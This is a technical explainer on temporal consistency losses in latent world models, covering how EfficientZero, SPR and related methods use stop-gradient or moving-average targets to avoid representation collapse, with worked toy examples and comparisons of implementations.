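# Temporal consistency losses in latent world models: EfficientZero and representation collapse

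## What a latent world model learns from, and what collapse means

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards how to act. Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts the results of their actions, and use it to plan. A latent world model makes these predictions in a compact numerical code instead of in images. A temporal consistency loss trains such a model to predict the code of the next observation. A network can minimize this loss by giving every observation the same code, a failure called collapse. EfficientZero, a 2021 agent that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play each, added this loss as one of its three main changes to its predecessor, MuZero.

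### The parts of an agent

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a video frame, and chooses an action. It then gets a reward, a single number such as the points it has just scored. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there on. The agent stores its observations, actions and rewards in a replay buffer and draws training examples from it, so it can learn from the same experience many times.

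The policy, the value estimate and the world model are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights. A loss measures how wrong their outputs are. The gradient of the loss is how fast the loss changes as each weight increases, and training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. When one network's output is another's input, the gradient passes back through both, so an error in a predicted reward can change the network that encoded an observation several steps earlier.

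### MuZero's three functions

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three functions that learn together:

- The encoder $h$ turns the recent observations into a latent state $s$, a vector or tensor of numbers. MuZero papers call it the representation function.
- The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and a predicted next latent state.
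- The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value.

For training, MuZero draws a stretch of past play from the replay buffer and encodes only its starting point. It then unrolls the model: it applies $g$ to its own last output $K$ times (five in the original experiments), feeding in the actions that the agent really took. At each unrolled step $k$ it compares three predictions with three targets:

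$$L_t=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^{r}(u_{t+k},r_t^{k})+\ell^{v}(z_{t+k},v_t^{k})+\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},p_t^{k})\Big]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the predicted reward $r$ with the observed reward $u$. The second compares the predicted value $v$ with a value target $z$, which in Atari is the sum of the next few observed rewards and the agent's estimate of everything after them. Researchers call this target bootstrapped because part of it is an estimate. The third compares the predicted policy $p$ with the policy $\pi$ that a search produced at that moment. The last term only penalizes large weights $\theta$.

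No term in MuZero's loss directly constrains the latent state, so it need not match the true state of the game or contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues considered this a strength, since the model can use its capacity for whatever helps to predict rewards, values and policies.

MuZero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of actions inside the model. The root of the tree is the encoder's output for the present observation. Each simulation starts at the root and at every node takes the action with the highest sum of two terms, the average value found behind that action so far and a bonus for actions that the policy favours and the search has seldom visited. When it reaches an untried action, the search calls the dynamics function for a reward and a new latent state, calls the prediction function for that state's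 policy and value, and updates the averages along the path back to the root. After 50 simulations in Atari, or 800 in board games, the visit counts at the root become the policy from which the agent draws its move, and later the target $\pi$ in the loss. Only the root comes from a real observation, while a node four actions deep comes from four applications of the dynamics function. A bad unrolled state therefore gives a bad reward and a bad value at that node, which steers the search towards the wrong moves and makes the agent store a wrong policy target.

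### Two hours of play

How well this works depends heavily on the amount of data. The usual test with little data is Atari 100k, a set of 26 games in which the agent may take 100,000 steps per game. Each action lasts four frames, so 100,000 steps are 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play at normal speed. *JEDI* (2026), a world-model paper, still uses this protocol.

Raw points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

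$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}$$

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and the human tester gets 1. The two reference values are fixed for each game; *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists them and traces them to earlier work by Mnih and colleagues. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the human 30.5. EfficientZero earned 414.1, a score of 14.3. In Private Eye, it earned 96.7 points to the human's 69,571.3, a score of about 0.001. A few games like Breakout can raise the mean a lot, so papers report the median too. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a mean of 1.943 and a median of 1.090 for EfficientZero.

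In Ye and colleagues' own run, MuZero reached a median of 0.227 on the same budget. The original MuZero had reached a median of about 20 on a larger set of 57 games, but with 20 billion frames, 50,000 times as many. They attribute part of the gap to a lack of supervision for the world model, whose three training signals they think are together too weak to teach the dynamics function how the game changes. The reward is one number per step, and in many games it is nearly always zero. The value target is noisy because it contains the agent's own estimates. The policy target comes from a search that uses the model being trained.

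The argument is plausible, but the low score does not establish it. MuZero's results with billions of frames show that the same three signals can be enough when data is plentiful, so the argument applies only when data is limited. Ye and colleagues also named two other causes: the exact timing of a reward is hard to predict, and value targets become outdated when the stored play comes from an older policy. Only experiments that remove one remedy at a time can separate the three causes.

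### The consistency loss and its trivial solution

The remedy for thin supervision uses something that the replay buffer already holds, namely the next observation. The agent encodes it and trains the model to predict the result:

$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\lVert\, g(h(o_t),a_t)-h(o_{t+1})\,\rVert^2$$

Here $g$ stands for its latent output alone, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. Hlynsson, Schüler and colleagues (2020), in *Latent representation prediction networks*, trained a planner on this objective without any reward signal. EfficientZero adds a variant to MuZero's losses that passes the two sides through small extra networks before comparing them. Its latent state has at least a few hundred numbers, so each step supplies hundreds of targets where the reward supplied one. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) lists this loss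 as one of two main additions meant to improve MuZero's dynamics function; the other trains a decoder to rebuild the observation from the latent state. The consistency loss differs from the "self-consistency" of Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, which makes a model's predicted rewards and values agree with each other and does not compare latent states with encoded observations.

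Counting targets flatters the loss somewhat, because the encoder produces all of those hundreds of numbers and the encoder is itself still learning. Suppose it returns the same vector $c$ for every observation, and the dynamics function returns its input whatever the action. Then $h(o_t)=h(o_{t+1})=c$ and $g(c,a_t)=c$, so the loss is

$$\lVert c-c\rVert^2=0$$

for every transition in any dataset. Hlynsson and colleagues point out that such a representation is perfectly predictable and useless for planning, since a planner has to tell states apart. They concluded that the objective needs a constraint or a further loss term.

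An agent like EfficientZero already trains with value and policy losses, which discourage collapse. If the latent state were constant, the prediction function would give the same value and policy throughout the game, and these losses would penalise that wherever their targets differ. They discourage collapse less when rewards are rare.

### Collapse and rank in a toy example

A two-by-two board with a single counter has four possible observations: A has the counter at bottom left, B at bottom right, C at top left and D at top right. One action moves the counter to the other column, and a second action moves it to the other row. If the latent state has two numbers, a sensible encoder would record the column in the first and the row in the second, each as 0 or 1. The dynamics function can then predict every next latent state exactly by replacing the first number $x$ with $1-x$ when the column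 changes, and doing the same to the second when the row changes.

| Encoder | A | B | C | D | Rank | Lowest consistency error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Dimensional collapse | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Complete collapse | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

In complete collapse, all four observations share one latent state. In dimensional collapse, the latent states still differ, but only along the diagonal, because the encoder has kept only the column and not the row. An agent that earned its reward in the top row could not learn where to go using these latent states. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) defines the two failures the same way for image encoders: the vectors shrink to a single point, or they span fewer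 dimensions than are available.

Rank measures the extent of collapse. If the latent states are the rows of a matrix and we subtract their average from each row, the rank of the resulting matrix is the number of independent directions along which the states vary. Without this subtraction, four copies of (1, 1) would have rank 1 instead of 0, so complete collapse would look partial.

Real latent states are never as clear-cut as the examples in the table, and a direction along which they barely vary still counts towards the rank. Jing and colleagues therefore looked at the singular values of the covariance matrix, which measure how much the vectors vary along each independent direction. For the three encoders in the table, these are (0.25, 0.25), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0). They then used a large photo collection to train SimCLR, a method that pushes the codes of different images apart, and a number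 of the 128 singular values dropped to zero. So a method can prevent complete collapse and still allow dimensional collapse, at least with photographs.

Low rank is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that an encoder maps different observations to the same point. An encoder that mapped the four observations to (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) would also have rank 1, yet it would keep all four apart. The second number is redundant because it repeats the first. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes dimensional collapse as this kind of redundancy between the dimensions of a representation.

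All three encoders reach zero in the last column of the table, so a low consistency loss is no evidence of a good encoder. Now suppose that a change of column also moves the counter to the other row half of the time. From A, the informative encoder's best prediction is (1, 0.5), which misses each of the two possible outcomes by a squared distance of 0.25. Both collapsed encoders still score zero. Minimizing this loss alone now favors an encoder that drops the row, because the row can't be predicted.

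### Latent drift

Latent drift is a different fault, which can occur even when the encoder works correctly. With the informative encoder, an agent might start from A and change column, then row. The encoder would map the two resulting boards to (1, 0) and (1, 1), while the dynamics function might produce (3, 2) and (3, 3). MuZero's losses allow this because the prediction function can learn the right value for (3, 2) as well as for (1, 0). But it then has to learn the value of the same board twice, and what it learns from real observations may not carry over to the states that the search visits.

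de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, saw drift directly. They trained MuZero with latent states of four or eight numbers on MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, and projected the latent states into three dimensions. The encoder had recovered much of the layout of positions and speeds, although it had learned only from reward-derived targets. Yet when they encoded every observation of a successful run, and then unrolled the same run from its first observation, the two paths lay in separate regions. They report seeing this repeatedly across experiments.

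Ye and colleagues found a similar gap in Atari. They froze trained agents and fitted a decoder that turns latent states back into screens. The decoder reconstructed screens well from encoded observations whether or not the agent had trained with the consistency loss, but it produced recognisable screens from unrolled states only when the agent had. Because the decoder was trained to invert the encoder, its failure without the loss mainly shows that the unrolled states lie in a different part of the latent space from the encoded ones. They may still contain much of the same information in another form.

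The consistency loss measures drift. In the toy case, the error is 8 at each of the two steps. Training can reduce this error by moving the prediction towards the encoding or the encoding towards the prediction, and the second can end in collapse. De Vries and colleagues therefore blocked the gradient through the encoded target, so that their version of the loss would train the dynamics function to match the encoder and not the reverse.

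## How EfficientZero computes its consistency loss

The simplest consistency loss is the squared distance between a predicted latent state and the encoding of the next observation. EfficientZero instead passes both through small extra networks and measures the angle between the outputs. Ye and colleagues adapted this design from SimSiam, which trains image encoders by comparing two altered copies of the same picture. SPR, an earlier Atari agent, used a similar loss to improve its encoder, but it did not plan with the model it trained, as EfficientZero does.

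### From screens to latent states

Each training step draws 256 stretches of past play from the replay buffer. A stretch contains a starting observation $o_t$, the next five actions and the five observations that followed. An observation is a stack of four colour frames, because a single frame would not show which way a ball is moving. Each frame is 96 by 96 pixels, so an observation contains 110,592 numbers. The game runs for four frames between one action and the next, so the stack covers 16 frames of play.

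The encoder $h$ halves the height and width of this stack four times, from 96 to 6, and outputs 64 numbers for each of the 36 remaining cells. The latent state is therefore a 6 × 6 × 64 tensor of 2,304 numbers, 1/48 as many as in the observation. Its cells form a coarse map of the screen, with each cell mainly describing one part.

The dynamics function $g$ appends the action to this map as a 65th plane. A convolution then computes a change for each cell from that cell and its neighbours, and $g$ adds the change to the old latent state. One more block of layers produces the prediction, compared with 16 such blocks in MuZero. Ye and colleagues introduced the addition so that information from earlier states is kept through repeated predictions. Adding a change to the old state suits games in which most of the screen stays the same from one step to the next. It also makes it easy for $g$ to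 return its input unchanged whatever the action, which is half of the trivial solution.

### Comparing the prediction with the target

Write $\hat s_{t+1}=g(h(o_t),a_t)$ for the predicted latent state and $s_{t+1}=h(o_{t+1})$ for the encoding of the observation that followed. Both go through the projector $P_1$, and the prediction alone continues through the predictor head $P_2$. The loss is the negative cosine of the angle between the two outputs:

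$$L_{\text{consistency}}=-\cos\Big(P_2\big(P_1(\hat s_{t+1})\big),\;\operatorname{sg}\big(P_1(s_{t+1})\big)\Big),\qquad \cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

The symbol sg marks the stop-gradient: training treats the target as a constant and adjusts no weights through it.

The projector has three fully connected layers and the predictor head has two. Both have hidden layers of 512 numbers and outputs of 1,024. Between layers, they apply batch normalization, which rescales each number using its average and spread over the current batch. These layer sizes imply that the two heads, which are outside the world model, have about three million weights, roughly seven times as many as the encoder and the layers that predict the next latent state combined.

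Suppose the heads produced only two numbers each, with a target of (1, 0) and a prediction of (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, so the loss is −0.6. The loss ranges from −1 at best, when the two vectors point the same way, to 1 at worst, when they point in opposite directions. EfficientZero gives this loss a weight of 2, so it contributes −1.2 to the total loss.

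The length of the vectors has no effect, so a prediction of (6, 8) would also score −0.6. Otherwise, the cosine measures much the same thing as squared distance, which for two vectors of length 1 equals $2-2\cos$, or 0.8 in the example.

Training moves the prediction in the direction (0.64, −0.48), which turns it towards the target. The stop-gradient prevents training from also moving the target in the direction (0, 0.8), towards the prediction.

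### Five steps and four losses

EfficientZero repeats the comparison at each of five unrolled steps, matching the prediction at step $k$ with the encoding of $o_{t+k}$. It therefore encodes six observations per unrolled sequence, while MuZero encodes one, but the five extra encodings need no backward pass.

The later steps are harder to predict than the first, partly because successive observations overlap. The stack at step 1 shares three of its four frames with the starting stack, so the model has already received most of what it must predict. The target comes entirely from new frames only at steps 4 and 5.

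The total loss combines the consistency loss with the losses for reward, policy and value:

$$L=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=0}^{4}\Big[L^{\text{reward}}_{i}+L^{\text{policy}}_{i}+0.25\,L^{\text{value}}_{i}+2\,L^{\text{consistency}}_{i+1}\Big]$$

MuZero's small penalty on large weights also remains. In pseudocode, with `obs[0]` for the starting observation, one training step is:

```
s = encoder(obs[0])
total = 0

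for k in 1 to 5:
    total += policy_loss(s) + 0.25 * value_loss(s)

    s = dynamics(s, action[k-1])        # predicted latent state
    total += reward_loss(s)

    target = stop_gradient(projector(encoder(obs[k])))
    guess  = predictor_head(projector(s))
    total += 2 * (-cosine(guess, target))

update all weights to reduce total / 5
```

A stretch may run past the end of a game, where there are no more observations. OpenDILab's *Source code for lzero.policy.efficientzero*, a reimplementation of the agent, multiplies the consistency loss by zero at those steps.

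The consistency loss has eight times the weight of the value loss (2 versus 0.25), but not necessarily eight times the influence, because the two losses have different scales. The value network predicts a distribution over 601 categories, and a uniform guess gives a loss of $\ln 601\approx 6.4$, or 1.6 after weighting. The weighted consistency loss always lies between −2 and 2. Each loss's effect on the encoder depends on its gradient, which can't be determined from these figures.

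### Which weights the loss changes

The encoder and the projector each appear on both sides of the comparison. Gradient reaches them through the prediction and not through the target:

| Weights | Loss at step 1 | Loss at step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor head | yes | yes |
| Projector, applied to the prediction | yes | yes |
| Dynamics function | yes, through one application | yes, through five applications |
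| Encoder, applied to $o_t$ | yes | yes |
| Encoder and projector, applied to the later observation | no | no |
| Reward, value and policy networks | no | no |

The gradient of the step 5 loss passes back through the dynamics function five times, and training sums the five contributions to update the function's weights. The gradient then reaches the encoder through $o_t$. The step 5 loss compares the fifth prediction with $o_{t+5}$ and does not use the observations from steps 1 to 4.

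The loss therefore still trains the encoder despite the stop-gradient. Training can lower the loss by changing the representation of $o_t$ so that the future is easier to predict. The same weights also encode the targets, so every update changes the targets too, even though no gradient passes through them.

Ye and colleagues initialize the last layer of the reward, value and policy networks to zero. A layer of zeros passes no gradient back to its input, so at the first update only the consistency loss can send gradient to the encoder and the dynamics function. The other losses also send gradient to them once their last layers have moved away from zero.

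Implementations differ in how much they reduce the gradient from step 5. *Remaking EfficientZero (as best I can)*, a programmer's account of an independent version, includes code that halves the gradient at every unrolled latent state. A loss at step 1 then reaches the encoder at half strength and a loss at step 5 at one thirty-second, before counting any effect of the dynamics function itself. The programmer explains that halving stops the total from growing in proportion to the number of steps. The five factors add up to 31/32 instead of 5. OpenDILab instead divides the whole gradient by five, in line with the average in the formula, so distant predictions affect what the encoder learns much more than they do with halving.

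### Why the later observation is the target

The loss would have the same value if the stop-gradient were on the prediction, but training would then change the encoder to match the prediction. Ye and colleagues chose the encoding of the later observation as the target because it may describe what happened more accurately. The encoder receives the actual screen at $t+1$, while the dynamics function has only the earlier latent state and the action.

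In Pong, for example, the model may predict that the ball will pass the paddle when it actually bounces back. Because the target is the encoding of the later observation, the dynamics function learns to predict the bounce. If the prediction were the target instead, the encoder would learn to represent a returning ball as a lost one, which would harm the search because its root state comes from the encoder.

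The argument depends on the encoder already representing the screen reasonably well. Early in training it doesn't, so the target is a nearly arbitrary function of the next screen. The dynamics function can still learn from this target because different screens can produce different targets, but the target doesn't yet describe the game accurately.

### Why the search uses latent states and not projections

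The search never calls the projector or the predictor head, so they add no computation during play. Ye and colleagues offer little theory for this choice. They remark that self-supervised methods commonly take their features from the second or third layer from the end, "for some reason".

The dynamics function and the reward, value and policy networks all take a 6 × 6 × 64 tensor as input. A projection is a list of 1,024 numbers without the tensor's spatial layout, and none of these networks has learned to use it. The loss also does not constrain the projection's magnitude, so two projections with a perfect score may still differ in scale.

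The projector maps 2,304 numbers to 1,024, so different latent states can have the same projection. A loss of −1 therefore does not guarantee that the predicted latent state equals the encoded one, and latent drift that leaves the projection unchanged could remain. In the decoder experiment by Ye and colleagues, unrolled states from a model trained with the loss decoded into recognisable screens, which suggests that the remaining drift was modest in the cases they showed.

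### A constant output gets a perfect score

With the trivial solution, in which all screens share one latent state, the projector gives one vector $q$ for every prediction and every target. The predictor head has only to map $q$ to itself, and the loss is

$$-\cos(q,q)=-1$$

at all five steps of every stretch. After weighting, each step contributes −2, which beats the −1.2 of the worked example, although the latent state carries no information.

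Batch normalization does not rule out this solution. If all examples in a batch are identical, it subtracts their common value and leaves the same learned constant for each, which the next layer can turn into a non-zero $q$. The stop-gradient does not rule it out either, because it changes how training updates the weights but not the loss at any given weights. If the stop-gradient prevents collapse, it must do so by keeping training away from the constant solution.

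### The value prefix and the off-policy correction

EfficientZero also made two other main changes to MuZero.

EfficientZero predicts the value prefix, which is the discounted sum of rewards from the start of the unroll up to a given step, instead of each separate reward. It does this because predicting that a player will miss the ball is easier than predicting the exact step at which the point is lost. An LSTM, a network with a memory, reads the unrolled latent states in order and estimates the sum at every step. The agent clears this memory after five steps.

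The off-policy correction adjusts value targets computed from old play. Ye and colleagues use five observed rewards when the play is fresh and one fewer for every 30,000 training steps of age, down to a minimum of one. To estimate the value of what follows those rewards, they run a new search with recent weights and use the average value at its root, whereas MuZero would use the value network's direct estimate.

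### Where the published code departs from the paper

OpenDILab's code agrees with the paper on the central points. It computes the consistency target by encoding the later observation with the current network weights, blocks the gradient through that target, and uses the same loss coefficients as the paper. It also keeps an older copy of the networks for other purposes, but does not use it for the consistency target.

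Several default settings differ, though a user can change them for a particular experiment:

| Setting | Ye and colleagues | OpenDILab default |
|---|---|---|
| Random image shifts and intensity changes | on | off |
| Preference for examples with large value errors | on | off |
| Discount factor per agent step | 0.997⁴ ≈ 0.988 | 0.997 |
| Limit on gradient size | 5 | 10 |

The image changes probably matter least for the consistency loss. Ye and colleagues removed them in eight games and found broadly similar performance. OpenDILab also applies the policy and value losses to the fifth unrolled state, while the sum in the paper stops at the fourth. OpenDILab's *Source code for lzero.model.sampled_efficientzero_model* sets the projector's hidden width to 1,024, while Ye and colleagues give 512. By the same count as before, the larger width more than doubles the projector's weights.

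The instructions for the official code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *EfficientZero*, list the new search for value targets as optional and warn that it needs more GPU workers. The quick-start command leaves it out, so someone who runs that command may get only the shorter run of observed rewards, without the full off-policy correction. The same instructions suggest projection layers of 256 and 64 for a smaller model, so the method does not require the sizes used in the paper.

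Users have also asked about the latent state in the official repository's GitHub issues. In March 2022, one asked about a "state_norm" option that the paper does not explain. Ye and colleagues report using no normalization of the state beyond batch normalization, so the option was presumably off in their experiments. Another user asked what adding the old latent state does in the dynamics function.

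Two details in the paper's appendix look like mistakes. It gives the convolution in the dynamics function $g$ a stride of 2, but the stride must be 1. A stride of 2 would shrink the 6 by 6 map to 3 by 3, and $g$ could not add the old latent state to the result. The appendix also lists the LSTM among the value network's layers, but its equations put the LSTM in the network that predicts the value prefix. OpenDILab's code follows the equations.

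*Remaking EfficientZero (as best I can)* describes a simpler loss, the cosine between the latent states themselves, and does not mention a projector or predictor head. Its value prefix adds up rewards without discounting them. This version learned simple tasks such as balancing a pole but struggled on Atari. The programmer could not tell whether the cause was an error or too little training, so the result is not evidence that the two heads are necessary.

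## Choosing the prediction target: trainable, detached or moving average

EfficientZero computes its prediction target with the encoder's current weights and blocks the gradient through the target. Some agents let the gradient through, and others compute the target with an average of the encoder's past weights. The experiments comparing these options come from image learning and from agents other than EfficientZero.

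### Update rules and costs

Write $\theta$ for the encoder's current weights and $\xi$ for a second set of weights that an agent keeps only for computing targets. The possible targets for the observation $o_{t+1}$ are:

- trainable: $h_\theta(o_{t+1})$
- detached: $\operatorname{sg}\big(h_\theta(o_{t+1})\big)$
- moving average: $\operatorname{sg}\big(h_\xi(o_{t+1})\big)$

If the loss has a projector, the target passes through that too, and a moving-average target then uses averaged projector weights as well.

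A trainable target lets the loss pull the later encoding towards the prediction, and a detached target prevents this. Both change whenever the encoder does, while a moving-average target changes more slowly. After each update, the agent sets

$$\xi\leftarrow\tau\,\xi+(1-\tau)\,\theta$$

where the decay rate $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one weight has long been 1, and training moves it to 2 and leaves it there. With $\tau=0.99$, the averaged weight is 1.01 after one update and reaches 1.5 after 69. At $\tau=0$ the average equals the current weights, so a detached target is a special case of a moving-average one. At $\tau=1$ the target network never changes.

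| Target | Extra memory | Average age of the target's weights | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable | intermediate results for a backward pass through the target | 0 updates | none |
| Detached | none | 0 updates | none |
| Moving average | a second copy of the encoder and projector | $\tau/(1-\tau)$ updates | $\tau$, and sometimes a schedule for it |

The age is 9 updates at $\tau=0.9$, 99 at 0.99 and 999 at 0.999.

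A moving-average target would require a second copy of the networks, which in EfficientZero would add only about 2.3 million weights. A trainable target would take far more memory, because the backward pass would need the encoder's intermediate results for all 1,280 target observations in each training batch. The first layer's outputs alone come to 94 million numbers.

### BYOL and SimSiam

Both non-trainable targets became popular through methods that learn from photographs without labels. These methods train a network to predict the code of one altered copy of a photograph from another copy, with no actions or passage of time. To test the encoder, researchers freeze it and train a linear classifier on its output to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, where random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

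Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, introduced BYOL, which uses a moving-average target. They started from an odd result. A randomly initialised network scored 1.4% on this test, but a second network trained to predict the random network's outputs scored 18.8%. If predicting a poor target gives a better encoder, that encoder can supply the next target, and so on. BYOL does this continuously by letting the target network follow the trained one. The decay rate turned out to matter a great deal:

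| Decay rate $\tau$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (fixed random target) | 18.8% |
| 0.999 | 69.8% |
| 0.99 | 72.5% |
| 0.9 | 68.4% |
| 0 (detached target) | 0.3% |

BYOL also needed its predictor head. Without it, accuracy was 0.2% even with a moving-average target.

A detached target can work without a moving average, although the last row of the table suggests that it is useless. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020), which appeared a few months after the table's results, introduced SimSiam, the method from which EfficientZero takes its loss. SimSiam has a projector, a predictor head and a detached target, with no moving average, and it reached 67.7% accuracy. Removing only the stop-gradient reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

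They also checked that the second run had failed because it collapsed. Its loss quickly reached −1, the lowest possible value, and its scaled outputs stopped varying between photographs. In the run with the stop-gradient, each of the 2,048 output numbers had a standard deviation near $1/\sqrt{2048}\approx0.022$, as expected for vectors spread evenly in all directions. Both runs used the same predictor head and batch normalization, so neither prevents collapse by itself.

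SimSiam needs the predictor head even with the stop-gradient. Without the predictor, its outputs collapsed and accuracy was 0.1%. Batch normalization mainly made training easier. Removing it from both heads lowered accuracy to 34.6% but did not cause collapse.

BYOL with $\tau=0$ and SimSiam have much the same design, but BYOL scored 0.3% and SimSiam 67.7%, probably because their predictor heads learn at different speeds. When Grill and colleagues raised the predictor's learning rate in BYOL without a target network, it scored 66.5%. Raising the projector's learning rate as well gave only about 25%. They concluded that the predictor has to stay close to the best predictor for the current encoder, and that a slowly moving target helps it do so. A detached target can therefore work, but it depends more on the other settings than a moving average does.

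A moving average may still improve accuracy when collapse is not a problem. Chen and He trained both methods themselves for different numbers of passes through the photographs:

| Passes | BYOL (moving average) | SimSiam (detached) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 200 | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| 400 | 73.2% | 70.8% |
| 800 | 74.3% | 71.3% |

BYOL gained more from long training. The methods also differ in batch size and other details, so the final three-point gap may not come entirely from the choice of target.

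### SPR, a model-free agent with latent prediction

An image encoder of this kind has no other loss to keep its outputs informative, but a reinforcement-learning agent does. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020) applied BYOL's loss to Atari in an agent called SPR. SPR adds a dynamics function to Rainbow, a model-free agent that estimates the return of each action directly, and uses that function only to train the encoder.

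The encoder produces a 7 × 7 × 64 latent state. Two convolutional layers predict the next state from this state and an action, and SPR unrolls them for five steps. As in EfficientZero, a projector and a predictor head follow, and the loss is a negative cosine with a weight of 2. The projector is the first layer of the network that estimates returns, so the consistency loss also trains that layer. SPR's mean human-normalised score on Atari 100k rose from 0.570 with one prediction step to 0.704 with five. It was 0.507 when SPR only matched altered copies of the same observation, with no dynamics function.

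SPR has two versions. The first randomly shifts the images and changes their intensity, and uses $\tau=0$. The second leaves the images unchanged, randomly switches off half of the encoder's units during training, and uses $\tau=0.99$. SPR's best-known score comes from the first version, which has a detached target like EfficientZero's, even though SPR is usually cited for its moving-average target.

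In SPR, $\tau=0$ makes the target encoder's weights equal to the online encoder's, as the main text states. The pseudocode swaps $\tau$ and $1-\tau$ in the update rule, and under that rule $\tau=0$ would instead freeze the target encoder at its random initial weights. Ye and colleagues describe SPR's loss as based on BYOL and their own as based on SimSiam, but the version of SPR whose scores they compare with EfficientZero's uses the same type of target and differs in the heads.

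Schwarzer and colleagues also trained SPR with a trainable target. The table gives mean and median human-normalised scores over the 26 games:

| | Rainbow without the loss | SPR, trainable target | SPR, standard target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images unchanged | 0.240 / 0.204 | 0.375 / 0.208 | 0.463 / 0.307 |
| Images changed | 0.480 / 0.346 | 0.515 / 0.278 | 0.704 / 0.415 |

With changed images and a trainable target, the loss raised Rainbow's mean score by only 0.035, down from 0.224, and the median fell below Rainbow's. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute this to collapse. The scores aren't direct evidence of that, and complete collapse is unlikely because an agent that cannot tell screens apart could hardly match Rainbow. Dimensional collapse could explain the scores, but the consistency loss could also have lowered them without collapse, by interfering with learning the returns.

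Schwarzer and colleagues then tried nine decay rates from 0 to 0.999 on ten games, with ten runs per game. With augmented images, $\tau=0$ was clearly best. Without augmentation, the rate made little difference, and SPR learned at every setting. BYOL, by contrast, had performed very badly at $\tau=0$. They suggest that the gradient from SPR's loss for estimating returns discourages collapse.

They also suggest why a moving average might hurt when the images change. The random changes may already provide the stability that averaging offers, so averaging would only add a delay. An agent that learns more slowly at first also collects some of its limited experience with a worse policy. The delay is short, since SPR makes two updates per agent step and an average age of 99 updates is about 50 of the 100,000 steps. Any harm from it would have to come early in training. One possible remedy is to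 raise $\tau$ gradually, which they did not test.

SPR's results matter for EfficientZero because Ye and colleagues did not compare prediction targets. Their main ablation removes the whole consistency loss, and their appendix ablates the image augmentation and the two parts of the off-policy correction. No ablation keeps the loss but removes the stop-gradient or uses a moving-average target. The large benefit they report is therefore evidence for the loss as a whole, but it doesn't show whether a detached target is better than the alternatives.

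### Latent normalisation in TD-MPC2

A stop-gradient doesn't make every version of the loss work. When Schwarzer and colleagues replaced SPR's cosine similarity with the squared distance between unscaled vectors, the mean score fell to 0.047, barely above random play. They attribute this to collapse as well. One possible reason is that shrinking every latent state towards zero reduces the squared distance but leaves the cosine unchanged.

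TD-MPC, an agent that plans continuous movements such as those of robot limbs, uses squared distance. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) describes TD-MPC's target as a moving average and calls this the main defence against collapse in both TD-MPC and SPR. This account fits SPR only when the images are unchanged, and even then SPR was not sensitive to the moving average's decay rate.

The successor, *TD-MPC2* (2023), controls the scale inside the latent state itself. It divides the vector into groups and applies a softmax to each, a method called SimNorm:

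$$g_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

The sum runs over the numbers in one group, and the temperature $T$ sets how strongly the largest number dominates. The results in each group are positive and add up to 1. With groups of eight and $T=1$, the group (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) becomes one entry of 0.51 and seven of about 0.07. *TD-MPC2* uses SimNorm to address exploding gradients and reports that stable training depends on it.

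SimNorm prevents latent states from all shrinking to zero, which would lower the loss, and from growing without limit. It does not prevent complete collapse, since an encoder could still return 1/8 in every position for every observation. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems can improve machine-learning methods, includes the task of replacing SimNorm in TD-MPC2. The baselines include two simpler ways of fixing the vector's length and no normalisation at all.

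Accounts of TD-MPC2's target differ. *Sensorimotor World Models* lists it with TD-MPC among methods that use a moving-average target. *JEDI* cites TD-MPC2 as a precedent for its own combination of a stop-gradient and a slower encoder, which suggests that the target is detached. TD-MPC2 keeps a moving average of its value networks, which may be one source of the confusion.

JEDI instead slows its target by training the encoder at 0.3 times the learning rate of its dynamics function, a diffusion model that produces the next latent state by removing noise in several steps. Unlike a moving average, this lower learning rate also slows the encoder that the agent acts with. It avoids storing a second copy of the weights but adds a setting to tune. JEDI also limits the scale of its latent states by squeezing every number in them into the range from −3 to 3.

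### Return and rank in MuJoCo and MiniGrid

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) compares all three targets in deliberately simple agents. It also surveys earlier work and finds little agreement on which target to use. Of 13 methods or families of methods that predict latent states, three use trainable targets, six use detached ones and four use moving averages.

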